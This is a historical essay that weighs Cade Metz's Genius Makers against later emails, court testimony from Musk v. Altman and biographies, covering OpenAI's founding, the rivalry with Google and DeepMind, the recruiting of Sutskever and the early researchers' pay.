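# How Genius Makers tells the founding of OpenAI, and what later records show

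## The book and the records released after it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a small group of researchers and engineers announced it on 11 December 2015. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) describes the founding as part of a longer history of the people who built modern AI. The founders' emails to one another were still private when the book was published. Many are now public because Musk later sued OpenAI over its move away from the nonprofit form, and each side published correspondence to support its case.

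Metz covers AI for The New York Times and earlier wrote for Wired, according to the guest notes for the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*. A short profile printed with John Gilbey's review *Genius Makers* (2021), in Times Higher Education, mentions an English degree with some computer science and a first job as researcher and fact-checker at PC Magazine. Hackford's *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (2021) dates the idea for the book to 2016, when Metz was in Seoul watching a program beat a champion at the board game Go. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. OpenAI was a few months old at the time.

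The reporting goes back further than that. Gilbey reports more than 400 interviews over eight years. *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*, on the writer Calum Chace's website, reports 400 interviews for Wired and the Times and another 100 for the book. On either count, most of the material began as magazine and newspaper work, and some of it probably predates OpenAI.

Metz described the book's reporting method to Weights & Biases. People at large companies were often out of reach at first, so Metz would get a story from somebody else, then take it to them and ask for more. Metz gave the example of the 2012 auction in which the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two students sold their tiny company to Google for $44 million. The price was among the hardest facts to pin down, but several participants eventually confirmed it. Gilbey, who had interviewed at least four of the book's characters,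 recognised them in Metz's portraits, which supports the accuracy of the portraits more than that of the events. The Washington Post's reviewer was less generous, writing that "people are left out, and contributions are overlooked," as quoted on Book Marks' *Genius Makers* page.

OpenAI is a secondary subject in the book. The central character is Hinton, who spent decades working on neural networks (software that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units) while most of the field thought they were a dead end. Metz opens and closes the book with him. According to Victor Norman's 2022 journal review, also titled *Genius Makers*, the first part covers the early researchers, the second the companies competing to hire them, and the third the trouble that followed, such as fake images, biased data and military contracts. The final part is about the future and includes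 a chapter on AGI called "Religion". Norman mentions OpenAI once, in a list of five companies. Musk comes up as an early investor in DeepMind and later as a surprising advocate of caution.

According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a commercial digest of the book, Musk, Altman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that would share its discoveries widely, so that everyone could benefit from AI. They meant it as a counterweight to the big technology companies, which had the money and a strong hold on the few people who could do the work. The summary also says that OpenAI joined those companies in bidding for researchers, and that it later became less open as its staff saw more risk in what they were building.

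Shortform is a poor source for detail, and one garbled sentence credits Metz with an aim that can only have been the founders'. But its outline fits what Metz said in his 2021 interview with Weights & Biases. He said DeepMind and OpenAI were both "founded on the notion that they are going to build AGI", and that people at the top of both labs really believed it. He also asked how many times OpenAI's leaders had gone back and forth over whether to be a nonprofit, and over whether to share the technology or withhold it.

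### The people, as they stood in 2015

Six names recur in every version of the story.

- Elon Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had put money into DeepMind before Google bought it.
- Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), an investor in very young companies. The founders first planned OpenAI as part of it.
- Greg Brockman was an engineer who had recently left the payments company Stripe, where he had been chief technology officer.
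- Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, was a researcher at Google. Fortune (2023) described the fight to recruit him as a big reason why Musk and Larry Page are no longer friends.
- Larry Page, co-founder of Google, was its chief executive that summer and had been close to Musk for more than a decade.
- Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, led DeepMind, by then a part of Google.

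### What came out later, and who released it

Metz was the first to return to the subject, in a long New York Times article written with three colleagues and published in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and taken him back. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two who attended the July 2015 birthday party where Musk and Page argued about AI. Several of its key claims rest on unnamed people "familiar with" a meeting or a plan. Some reprints are shortened, but a fuller copy, World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, keeps details such as the private room at the Rosewood hotel where Musk, Altman and several researchers dined.

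The Times reporters had no side to defend in the quarrel between Musk and Altman, but they did argue that the founders' position was a "brain-stretching paradox," in which the people who professed the most worry about AI were among the keenest to build it. Metz, the lead reporter, told Weights & Biases in 2021 that "my aim is not to judge," but he has since put the point more bluntly than the article did, tracing the founders' reasoning to ambition and ego in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*. The article is new reporting, but it is not a fully independent check on the book because Metz also wrote the book and now has a firmer view of its characters.

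OpenAI released its first batch of emails in March 2024, in a blog post responding to a lawsuit from Musk. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were among the signers. They chose messages in which Musk had backed raising large sums, including one with the line "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Because the defendants chose from their own files, they could have left out messages that helped Musk's side, even if the emails they released are genuine.

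The largest early release came in November 2024, when Musk's lawyers filed exhibits in his federal case, Musk v. Altman. The exhibits contain correspondence among Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from May 2015 onward. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the purpose he had funded it for, so his lawyers had good reason to look for early promises about the public good. OpenAI replied in December with a second post, titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

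Two reporters published books in 2025. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. An extract on Altman's firing relied on insider accounts, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and Kirkus Reviews quotes the investor Peter Thiel, an early OpenAI backer who talked to Hagey. A biographer relies on people who know the subject well, and many of the people who know Altman well have money or reputation tied to him. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published that May, draws on about 300 interviews, correspondence, internal chat messages and other documents. Hao had visited OpenAI's offices for MIT Technology Review before ChatGPT existed. Her title likens AI companies to colonial empires, and her choice of material probably serves that criticism.

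Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, followed in March 2026, according to the personal blog tianpan.co (2026). It gives the view from DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat, which the other records mostly lack. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co. These interviews strengthen the book but also slant it toward his view. Even so, *Book review: The Infinity Machine* points out that Mallaby says little about why DeepMind turned down a bid from Musk.

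The trial of Musk v. Altman, in Oakland in April and May 2026, added testimony and more documents. This is the least one-sided of the releases because both sides chose the exhibits and each could challenge the other's witnesses. Most readers see only a further selection of this material. Tech Emails, a website that collects such documents, lists eleven items from the case, dating from Altman's 2015 emails to Musk through text messages in 2023. Journalists' digests also mix different kinds of material. *Highlights musk v altman openai* places Musk's own emails next to passages from a filing by his lawyers, and even a detailed summary of a dinner is argument when a lawyer writes it.

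### Emails and memories

Emails are dated, often to the minute, and preserve what people wrote before anyone knew how things would turn out. On 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk at 12:35 p.m. that the announcement would go out at 1:30, and at 4:41 Musk sent the new team his congratulations. Interviews years later would not produce such a precise timeline. The precision also clears up apparent conflicts. *Keach Hagey recounts the January 2016 founding of OpenAI in San Francisco* places the laboratory's start in Brockman's apartment, a month after the announcement. Both dates can be right, since the founders told the press in December and people began work in January.

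But emails are not always reliable evidence of what happened. At the trial, lawyers showed Brockman a message in which he had asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, to donate to OpenAI. He had named Musk, Thiel and others as donors and added, "I'm personally donating $100,000." He never gave the money, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report from the courtroom.

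Published copies of the same record can differ. In one court exhibit, an email from the founders' later dispute over control, Sutskever describes weighing a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's website has the same sentence with "(even the non-solicit agreement)" instead. This small difference changes the meaning, and he can have sent only one version. Redactions remove more information. In January 2016 somebody wrote to Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI (publishing the code and research for anyone to use) might be dangerous. The argument is legible, but the writer's name is blacked out, so readers cannot judge what stake that person had in the matter.

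The written records leave out what the founders said only in conversation. Brockman began an email to Musk on 22 November 2015 with "Nice chatting earlier" and went on to refer to what he had said on the phone. Much of the persuading happened in calls and dinners, which only the people present can describe. Interviews with them give the setting, the tone of a quarrel and the reasons people gave themselves. But interviews also depend on memory, and by the time most of these people talked to the later authors, OpenAI was famous and Musk and Altman were no longer on speaking terms. That probably influenced some of what they remembered about 2015.

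### How the founders prepared the public story

The emails also show the founders planning how to present OpenAI to the press. In the same exchange of 22 November, Musk told Brockman that $100 million was too little to announce, because OpenAI would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to say $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On 8 December, he and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, about an hour apart. Musk thought these paragraphs mattered most because they would be "what the press mostly quotes".

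This continued after the launch. Shortly before one in the morning on 21 March 2016, Brockman wrote to Musk, copying Musk's aide Sam Teller. Wired had interviewed Brockman for an article about OpenAI, and the magazine's fact-checker had sent follow-up questions. Brockman wanted to "sync" on two of them so that the answers would be consistent with what Musk would say. He included his draft answers, one on whether OpenAI would always give its research away and the other on how AI might stay beneficial. Musk replied six hours later, "Sounds good."

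Organisations often agree on their answers to a fact-checker, and nothing in the exchange is improper, but it does weaken the check. If the checker had then asked Musk the same two questions, his matching answers would have confirmed nothing. The evidence covers only two answers for one article, and the emails do not show how much of the agreed wording Wired printed. Brockman did not name the article's author.

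The episode matters for *Genius Makers* because of how Metz checked what people told him. Some of the interviews behind the book were done for Wired, and his main safeguard was to check each person's story with others. That is a good way to catch a boast or a faulty memory, but it is much less useful against an account the founders had agreed on beforehand. They had begun to agree on an account of OpenAI's purpose, at least, before the laboratory was four months old.

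## Where the idea came from, and the quarrel with Google and DeepMind

Cade Metz traces OpenAI to Elon Musk's fear of what AI might become under Google's control. The publisher's description of *Genius Makers* calls OpenAI "a new lab founded by Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk" and places it in an arms race with Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Before the book came out, Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Musk was calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" on television and social media, and that Zuckerberg thought this alarmist.

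The detailed sequence comes from the 2023 New York Times article by Metz and colleagues, which begins in July 2015 at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday at a resort in Napa Valley. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Larry Page sat by a fire pit and argued about AI. Page expected that people would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. The two men stopped speaking soon after the party, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw".

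A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood, a Menlo Park hotel near the venture capital offices of Sand Hill Road. Metz and colleagues describe the hotel as a favourite place for making deals, and write that the dinner led to the creation of OpenAI later that year.

### The emails of May and June 2015

Altman had put the idea to Musk before the party, in an email on the evening of 25 May 2015 that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that many of the top 50 or so people in the field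 would join. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

On 24 June Altman came back with a plan. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", because he thought the future would be safest if many people held the power. He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. Five people would govern the project: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Altman also hoped Musk would visit the researchers about once a month, or at least support the project publicly, which would help with hiring. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

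By the end of June, the project had a purpose, a planned size, a building and Musk's approval. The idea of a lab that would get to AGI before Google therefore cannot have come from a quarrel in July or a dinner some weeks later. Metz and colleagues wrote only that the dinner led to OpenAI, which is defensible because the June plan had no researchers yet. Big Think later published a less careful retelling in which the idea for OpenAI "was hatched" at the Rosewood, but the idea was at least two months old by then.

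The emails don't rule out that the quarrel played a smaller part. When Musk agreed in June, he committed to very little, and Altman had not asked him for money. By late November, Musk was promising to cover whatever part of $1 billion other donors did not give. Anger at Page may be part of the reason his commitment grew in those five months.

Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that he was behind the idea for OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). But the earliest written proposal in the published correspondence is Altman's, and Musk's cautious reply does not read as if the idea had been his. This evidence is not conclusive, because Altman's June email mentions "the regulation letter" without explaining it. The two men were therefore already discussing AI, and either could have suggested a lab in conversation.

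Musk was already worried about Google. Ashlee Vance's biography of him, published that same May, describes a dinner at which Musk said that thinking about what Page might be building kept him awake. In the passage reprinted as Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Musk believed that Page meant well but "could produce something evil by accident". The press quickly picked this up, with BetaNews publishing *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) on 26 May, the day after Altman's first email. Altman may have written "someone other than Google" to appeal to a worry he already knew Musk had.

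### When the quarrel happened

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson tells what looks like the same story in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), but dates it to 2013. Page again uses the insult, which Isaacson spells "specist", at a birthday party in Napa Valley. Page asks why it would matter if machines overtook people, since that would only be the next stage of evolution, and Musk answers that he is "pro-human". Isaacson also arranges the surrounding events differently.

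| Event | Metz and colleagues | Isaacson |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel in Napa Valley | July 2015 | 2013 |
| DeepMind safety meeting at SpaceX | 14 August 2015 | No date, but placed before May 2015 |
| Dinner with Altman | Menlo Park, a few weeks after the party | Palo Alto, after May 2015 |

The two places given for the dinner hardly conflict, because Menlo Park and Palo Alto are neighbouring towns. The date of the quarrel matters much more. If it happened in July 2015, it came too late to inspire the lab. If it happened in 2013, it came before Google bought DeepMind and well before Altman's email, so it could have shaped how Musk received both, but it was hardly the last straw. Vance's book also quotes Page speaking fondly of Musk asking to stay the night: "He's kind of homeless, which I think is sort of funny." Fortune (2015) repeated the quotation that May. According to Fortune (2023), the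 magazine still included the pair in a list of unexpected best friends in 2016. A final break in 2013 is hard to reconcile with either the quotation or the list, although the list may rest on old material and Page may have spoken to Vance long before publication.

The later date has better support. Metz and his colleagues spoke to two people who were at the 2015 party, and they report Musk's age and a count of more than 30 guests. Isaacson had unusual access to Musk but names no other witness in his account of the argument. The two men may also have argued about this more than once. Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house, and a biographer could easily attach a remark from one evening to another.

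### Why Musk and Page stopped speaking

Metz and colleagues attribute the end of the friendship to the argument about AI. Musk gave another reason on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2023: "Really the breaking of the friendship was over OpenAI". He described the hiring of Ilya Sutskever away from Google as the key moment (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*).

If Musk was right on the podcast, starting the lab led to his break with Page, and not the other way round, as in the Times article. He said he helped to start the lab because of talks he had with Page "back when he and I were friends", and that the lab then ended the friendship. This fits the emails better, since Musk agreed to Altman's plan in June, before the party that supposedly turned him against Page. It is also less flattering to Musk, which is some reason to believe it, because he loses a friend over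 a hire rather than over the fate of humanity. None of these accounts quotes Page on the break.

Musk testified at the trial that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he placed the conversation in 2015. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a fuller account of the testimony. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk said he had then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an "open-source non-profit."

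The Courthouse News reporter noticed that Musk spoke in a monotone for most of his testimony but became animated when he talked about Page. He may well believe what he said. But if he meant the July party, the emails contradict him. He also had a reason to tell it this way, because he was suing over the alleged betrayal of a charity, and a founding story about saving humanity helped his case more than one about beating a competitor. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That verdict does not settle where the idea came from, because the case was about what OpenAI later became.

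### DeepMind's side

Musk's grievance against Google began with DeepMind, a company he had partly owned. He met its co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis later visited him at SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there. According to Isaacson, Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. Metz and colleagues add that the investment broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

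Musk also seems to have helped Google find DeepMind. Isaacson writes that he described the company to Page within weeks, and *Book review*, on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, suggests that Google may have become interested because Musk boasted about his investment. When Musk heard late in 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, for $650 million. Musk made a profit on his shares but no longer had a say in the company.

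DeepMind's founders had made the sale conditional on an independent board to oversee their AGI work. The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three people who spoke to the Times. Isaacson lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. Musk decided the board was worthless, and in Isaacson's account it never met again.

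Hassabis came to see the meeting as a betrayal. In the passages that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they exploited what they heard about DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him." Both men went on to back OpenAI, and Hoffman later sat on its board.

The June emails strengthen part of this complaint. If the Times has the right date, Musk hosted DeepMind's safety board seven weeks after writing "Agree on all" in reply to a plan for a competing lab. Hassabis had good reason to feel deceived. But the same emails weaken the charge that Musk used what he heard. Altman had already proposed the lab, its mission and its governors, so the meeting cannot have given Musk the idea, and the published correspondence does not show that he passed on anything he heard there. Hoffman is not on Altman's June list, and those emails do not show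 that he knew of the plan when he attended the meeting.

Hassabis's broader objection was that a second lab with the same goal would start a race. He hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful project, which people in the field call a "singleton". Musk has since come close to agreeing. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on AI, and that the effect may have been the opposite of what he wanted, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

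The Council on Foreign Relations, which hosted an event for Mallaby's book, notes that he talked to critics and rivals as well as to Hassabis. Mallaby's harshest judgement is that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. That is a claim about Musk's motives, and it comes from a book whose main character, Hassabis, had just fallen out with Musk.

*Genius Makers* already told some of this history in 2021. Victor Norman's review mentions Musk as an early investor in DeepMind, and *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz* describes the book's comparison of DeepMind and OpenAI as two labs with the same declared goal. The 2023 article gives the date of the SpaceX meeting and reports Musk's anger at losing DeepMind. Mallaby's book describes what Hassabis saw as a double-cross.

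### Fear and rivalry

Musk kept worrying about DeepMind after OpenAI opened. On 19 February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably rise above 10% but stay below 50% over the next two or three years. Two days later, Greg Brockman asked him how much OpenAI should pay new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote. If DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy."

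The message mixes fear with competitiveness, and the fear had some basis, because Hassabis did favour a single project. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman had decided at their dinner that many competing systems would be safer than a few under corporate control, because each could check the others. Anyone who believed that had reason to fear a DeepMind victory, however decent its leader. Google was also far ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015.

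Musk's fear of AI also came before the rivalry. He had been worried since his lunch with Hassabis, and in May 2015, when he had no AI lab of his own to protect, he used a private meeting with President Obama to urge regulation. Even after they had fallen out, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk" but added, "I think he does really care".

But Musk's remedies tended to put him in charge. He tried to buy DeepMind, and in 2017 he sought control of OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk wanted both profit and control, citing his push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was a defendant and had a motive to say so. The email that Sutskever sent Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, is better evidence because it was written years before any lawsuit. Internal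 Tech Emails prints it in full. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and for that reason they objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you."

That dispute shows more about Musk's motives than anything he did in 2015. At that time, fear of DeepMind and a wish to beat it were both reasons to start a lab, hire the best people and move fast. In 2017 the two motives called for different actions. Someone who mainly feared one person controlling AGI should have welcomed limits on his own power, but Musk answered his colleagues' objection by ending the discussion. His fear was probably sincere, but he seems to have feared AGI mostly in the hands of Page or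 Hassabis, and much less in his own.

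## Recruiting Sutskever and the first researchers

By the end of June 2015, Altman and Musk had agreed on a plan for a laboratory but had nobody to work in it. They came to care most about hiring Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google Brain, Google's own AI research team, separate from DeepMind. His work with Geoffrey Hinton in 2012 had shown that neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods. Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Sutskever have each described how he came to leave Google, but they credit different people.

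### The hallway and the dinner

Altman told Bloomberg that people kept recommending Sutskever to him, so he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and explained his idea. The two then agreed to meet for dinner. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, dates this to 2014. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's emails, since the lab was still a proposal with no researchers in June 2015, and a date in 2015 would fit better. The 2014 date may come from Altman's remark in the same interview about how far AGI was from the mainstream "in 2014".

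Other accounts begin with the dinner near Sand Hill Road that summer. In a blog post, Brockman dates it to August 2015 and lists Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". Sutskever named the same four people in an interview with his old university about two years later, though he had forgotten the restaurant's name (Haikara, *This U of T alum is leading AI research*). The New York Times article by Metz and colleagues mentions Musk, Altman and "several researchers", but not Brockman.

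Sutskever was undecided after the dinner. Brockman writes that he and Altman then "started rallying a team" but still lacked "an AI technical visionary".

### Brockman's part

Several of the first researchers met Brockman before they met Altman or Musk. Wojciech Zaremba, who was finishing a doctorate at New York University, recalled on a 2021 podcast that he overslept and missed the start of his first meeting with Brockman. According to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), he then met Altman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy at a gathering in Napa, where they talked about AGI. Brockman has since said that the Napa meeting produced a three-step technical plan that OpenAI followed for the next decade, according to Farnam Street's podcast page.

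Schulman was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley and knew some of the group through friends and early meetings about AI safety. He told the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he met Brockman and Sutskever early on and Altman later. He described a "game" in which "no one was sure exactly who'd be joining", until the group came together after many conversations. He also said that competing with DeepMind motivated at least one person but was not the group's main motive.

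Schulman's "game" helps explain why the founders worried so much about Sutskever. Joining would be less risky for a researcher with a good offer elsewhere if a scientist that well known had already joined. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, quotes the startup founder Chris Nicholson on this effect: "You are hiring everyone they attract."

By November, Sutskever was taking part in the planning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the fullest collection of the founders' correspondence, includes a 20 November message in which Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever. Two days later Brockman, who was already sending out offer letters, told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names for the lab. Yet on launch day, almost three weeks later, Musk still had to ask whether Sutskever had given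 "a solid yes".

Brockman's trial testimony in May 2026 explains the delay. He said that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", according to Local News Matters. Sutskever gave a similar account to Haikara, calling it "an extremely difficult decision" because he was very happy at Google Brain and "would be taking no risk by staying".

### The counteroffers of 11 December

The founders announced OpenAI during NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, held in Montreal that year. Rival labs could easily find many of the researchers OpenAI was hiring at the conference. On 11 December, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS".

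Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before those offers arrived. He thought the team cared mostly about the mission, but that the money would be "a good signal" that OpenAI would look after them. Musk called the matter his "absolute top priority", offered to phone anyone who seemed unsure, and asked about Sutskever. Altman answered, "yes committed committed. just gave his word." The announcement went out the same day.

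DeepMind may never have made the offers Altman feared. He was passing on something he had heard, and his later messages that day do not mention any actual bid. Brockman later gave a figure for only one DeepMind offer, $250,000 a year to Schulman, which was not massive by the standards of the field. Google bid much more for Sutskever, who testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* attributes the offer only to Google, while *Musk v Altman trial week 3* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, says that Google wanted him to work for DeepMind.

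The announcement by OpenAI (2015) named Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It listed seven other founding members: Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Zaremba. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the five advisers included the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel and the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

Musk and Altman exchanged two drafts of the announcement on 8 December, and both included a warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer." The published version has "the work is difficult" instead. The emails do not explain the change. Altman's plan to raise everyone's pay may have made the old wording awkward, or somebody may have decided against advertising low pay. Musk had told Altman that "the whole point" of the announcement was to attract talented people.

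### Who persuaded Sutskever

Musk has claimed most of the credit for the recruiting. In 2023 he described the contest for Sutskever as "mostly Demis [Hassabis] on one side and me on the other" and called it one of the hardest recruiting battles of his life, Mollman reports. At the trial he said that he had "recruited the key people" and, according to Dawn, named Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as the men who kept trying to hold on to Sutskever. All three may have tried, but Musk named different rivals in the two accounts.

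Brockman testified that he was the one who got Sutskever to agree. He said he spoke to Sutskever several times, pressed him as the launch deadline approached, and finally got a yes by text message. Brockman was a defendant with shares worth close to $30 billion, and his side stood to benefit from making Musk's role look small. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), he also testified that Altman was around far more often than Musk in the early days.

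The emails support Brockman on the final step. If Musk had obtained the commitment himself, he would not have needed to ask Altman about it. Altman did not say to whom Sutskever had given his word, which is consistent with Brockman's text message. But Musk may well have helped to persuade Sutskever earlier. He offered that day to call people "personally too", which suggests that he had already been making such calls, and Sutskever is the most likely person to have received one. Altman still called Musk a "talent magnet" in 2023, when he had no wish to flatter him. Musk's name and money probably made the project credible, while Brockman and Altman did most of the day-to-day hiring.

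Sutskever would be the best witness, but he has not publicly credited any one person with recruiting him. In the Toronto interview he talked about the dinner and how hard the choice was. His October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, is mainly about Altman's firing in 2023.

Metz's published accounts emphasize Musk's role. The publisher's description of Metz's book calls Musk the founder, and the 2023 Times article says he "built his own lab". Metz's 2018 article is closer to the emails because it says Musk and "other well-known figures" recruited the researchers together. Neither article says who persuaded Sutskever to join.

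### What OpenAI paid

On 21 February 2016, Brockman emailed Musk for advice about the first full-time offers since the launch, and described what OpenAI was paying. It had first offered the founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch it raised this to $275,000, at the low end of what Altman had proposed, and asked each person for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". The founders also received 0.25% of "YC stock", a share in the startups that Y Combinator backed. Brockman, Sutskever and Blackwell were "special cases", and the email does not give their pay.

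New recruits would get $175,000 and a yearly bonus of about $125,000, depending on performance. They could take the bonus as stock in YC or SpaceX. Brockman counted $125,000 as equal to 0.12% of YC. Nobody could sell that stock for about eight years, so he took 20% off its eventual value for each year of waiting. Working backwards gives the eventual value:

$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ = $125,000 ÷ 0.1678 ≈ $745,000

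Brockman rounded this to $750,000 and said it "sounds a lot more impressive", though he admitted that the stock was hard to value. The method is generous because taking off 20% a year in this way assumes that the stock grows by 25% a year. Growth of 20% a year would turn $125,000 into about $537,000.

By Brockman's figures, the founders' 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the time and would be worth about $1.55 million after eight years. He does not say in his email whether this was a single grant. The November 2015 offer letters had promised 0.25% of each YC "batch" (the group of startups that YC funded at one time) for which the person was present, which suggests repeated grants. The founders' pay was worth about $535,000 a year if they received $260,000 in stock every year, or about $340,000 a year if they received it once and stayed for four years.

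OpenAI's 2016 tax filing, which it had to publish as a nonprofit, lists the actual pay of a few people. Metz reported in 2018 that Sutskever had received more than $1.9 million, Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000 and Abbeel $425,000, all including signing bonuses. Goodfellow, previously a leading researcher at Google Brain, had joined in March, and Abbeel in June. OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for a staff of 52. These three therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the pay bill.

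| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Pay at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 | $275,000 and YC stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, a verbal offer | $275,000 and YC stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google | More than $800,000 from March to December 2016 |
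| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million from Google | More than $1.9 million in 2016 |

Metz's 2018 article also says that OpenAI, unlike the big internet companies, did not give its employees stock options. OpenAI had no shares of its own to offer, but the emails, which were still private in 2018, show it was offering stock in YC and SpaceX. Its first employees could therefore hope to earn more than the tax filing suggested.

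### Mission and money

Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI", and that others had done the same. Later evidence supports his claim about his own offers. Google's $6 million was about three times what he received in 2016, including a signing bonus. Brockman's email of February 2016, long before any lawsuit, also mentions the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya". Sutskever's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion, but he can hardly have counted on that when he joined a nonprofit in 2015.

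Zaremba also seems to have given up a great deal. Even if he received the YC stock every year, OpenAI's package was worth less than half of what Facebook had offered him, although that offer was only verbal and the figure comes from Brockman. Schulman gave up little or nothing, since his salary after the raise was higher than DeepMind's offer even without the stock.

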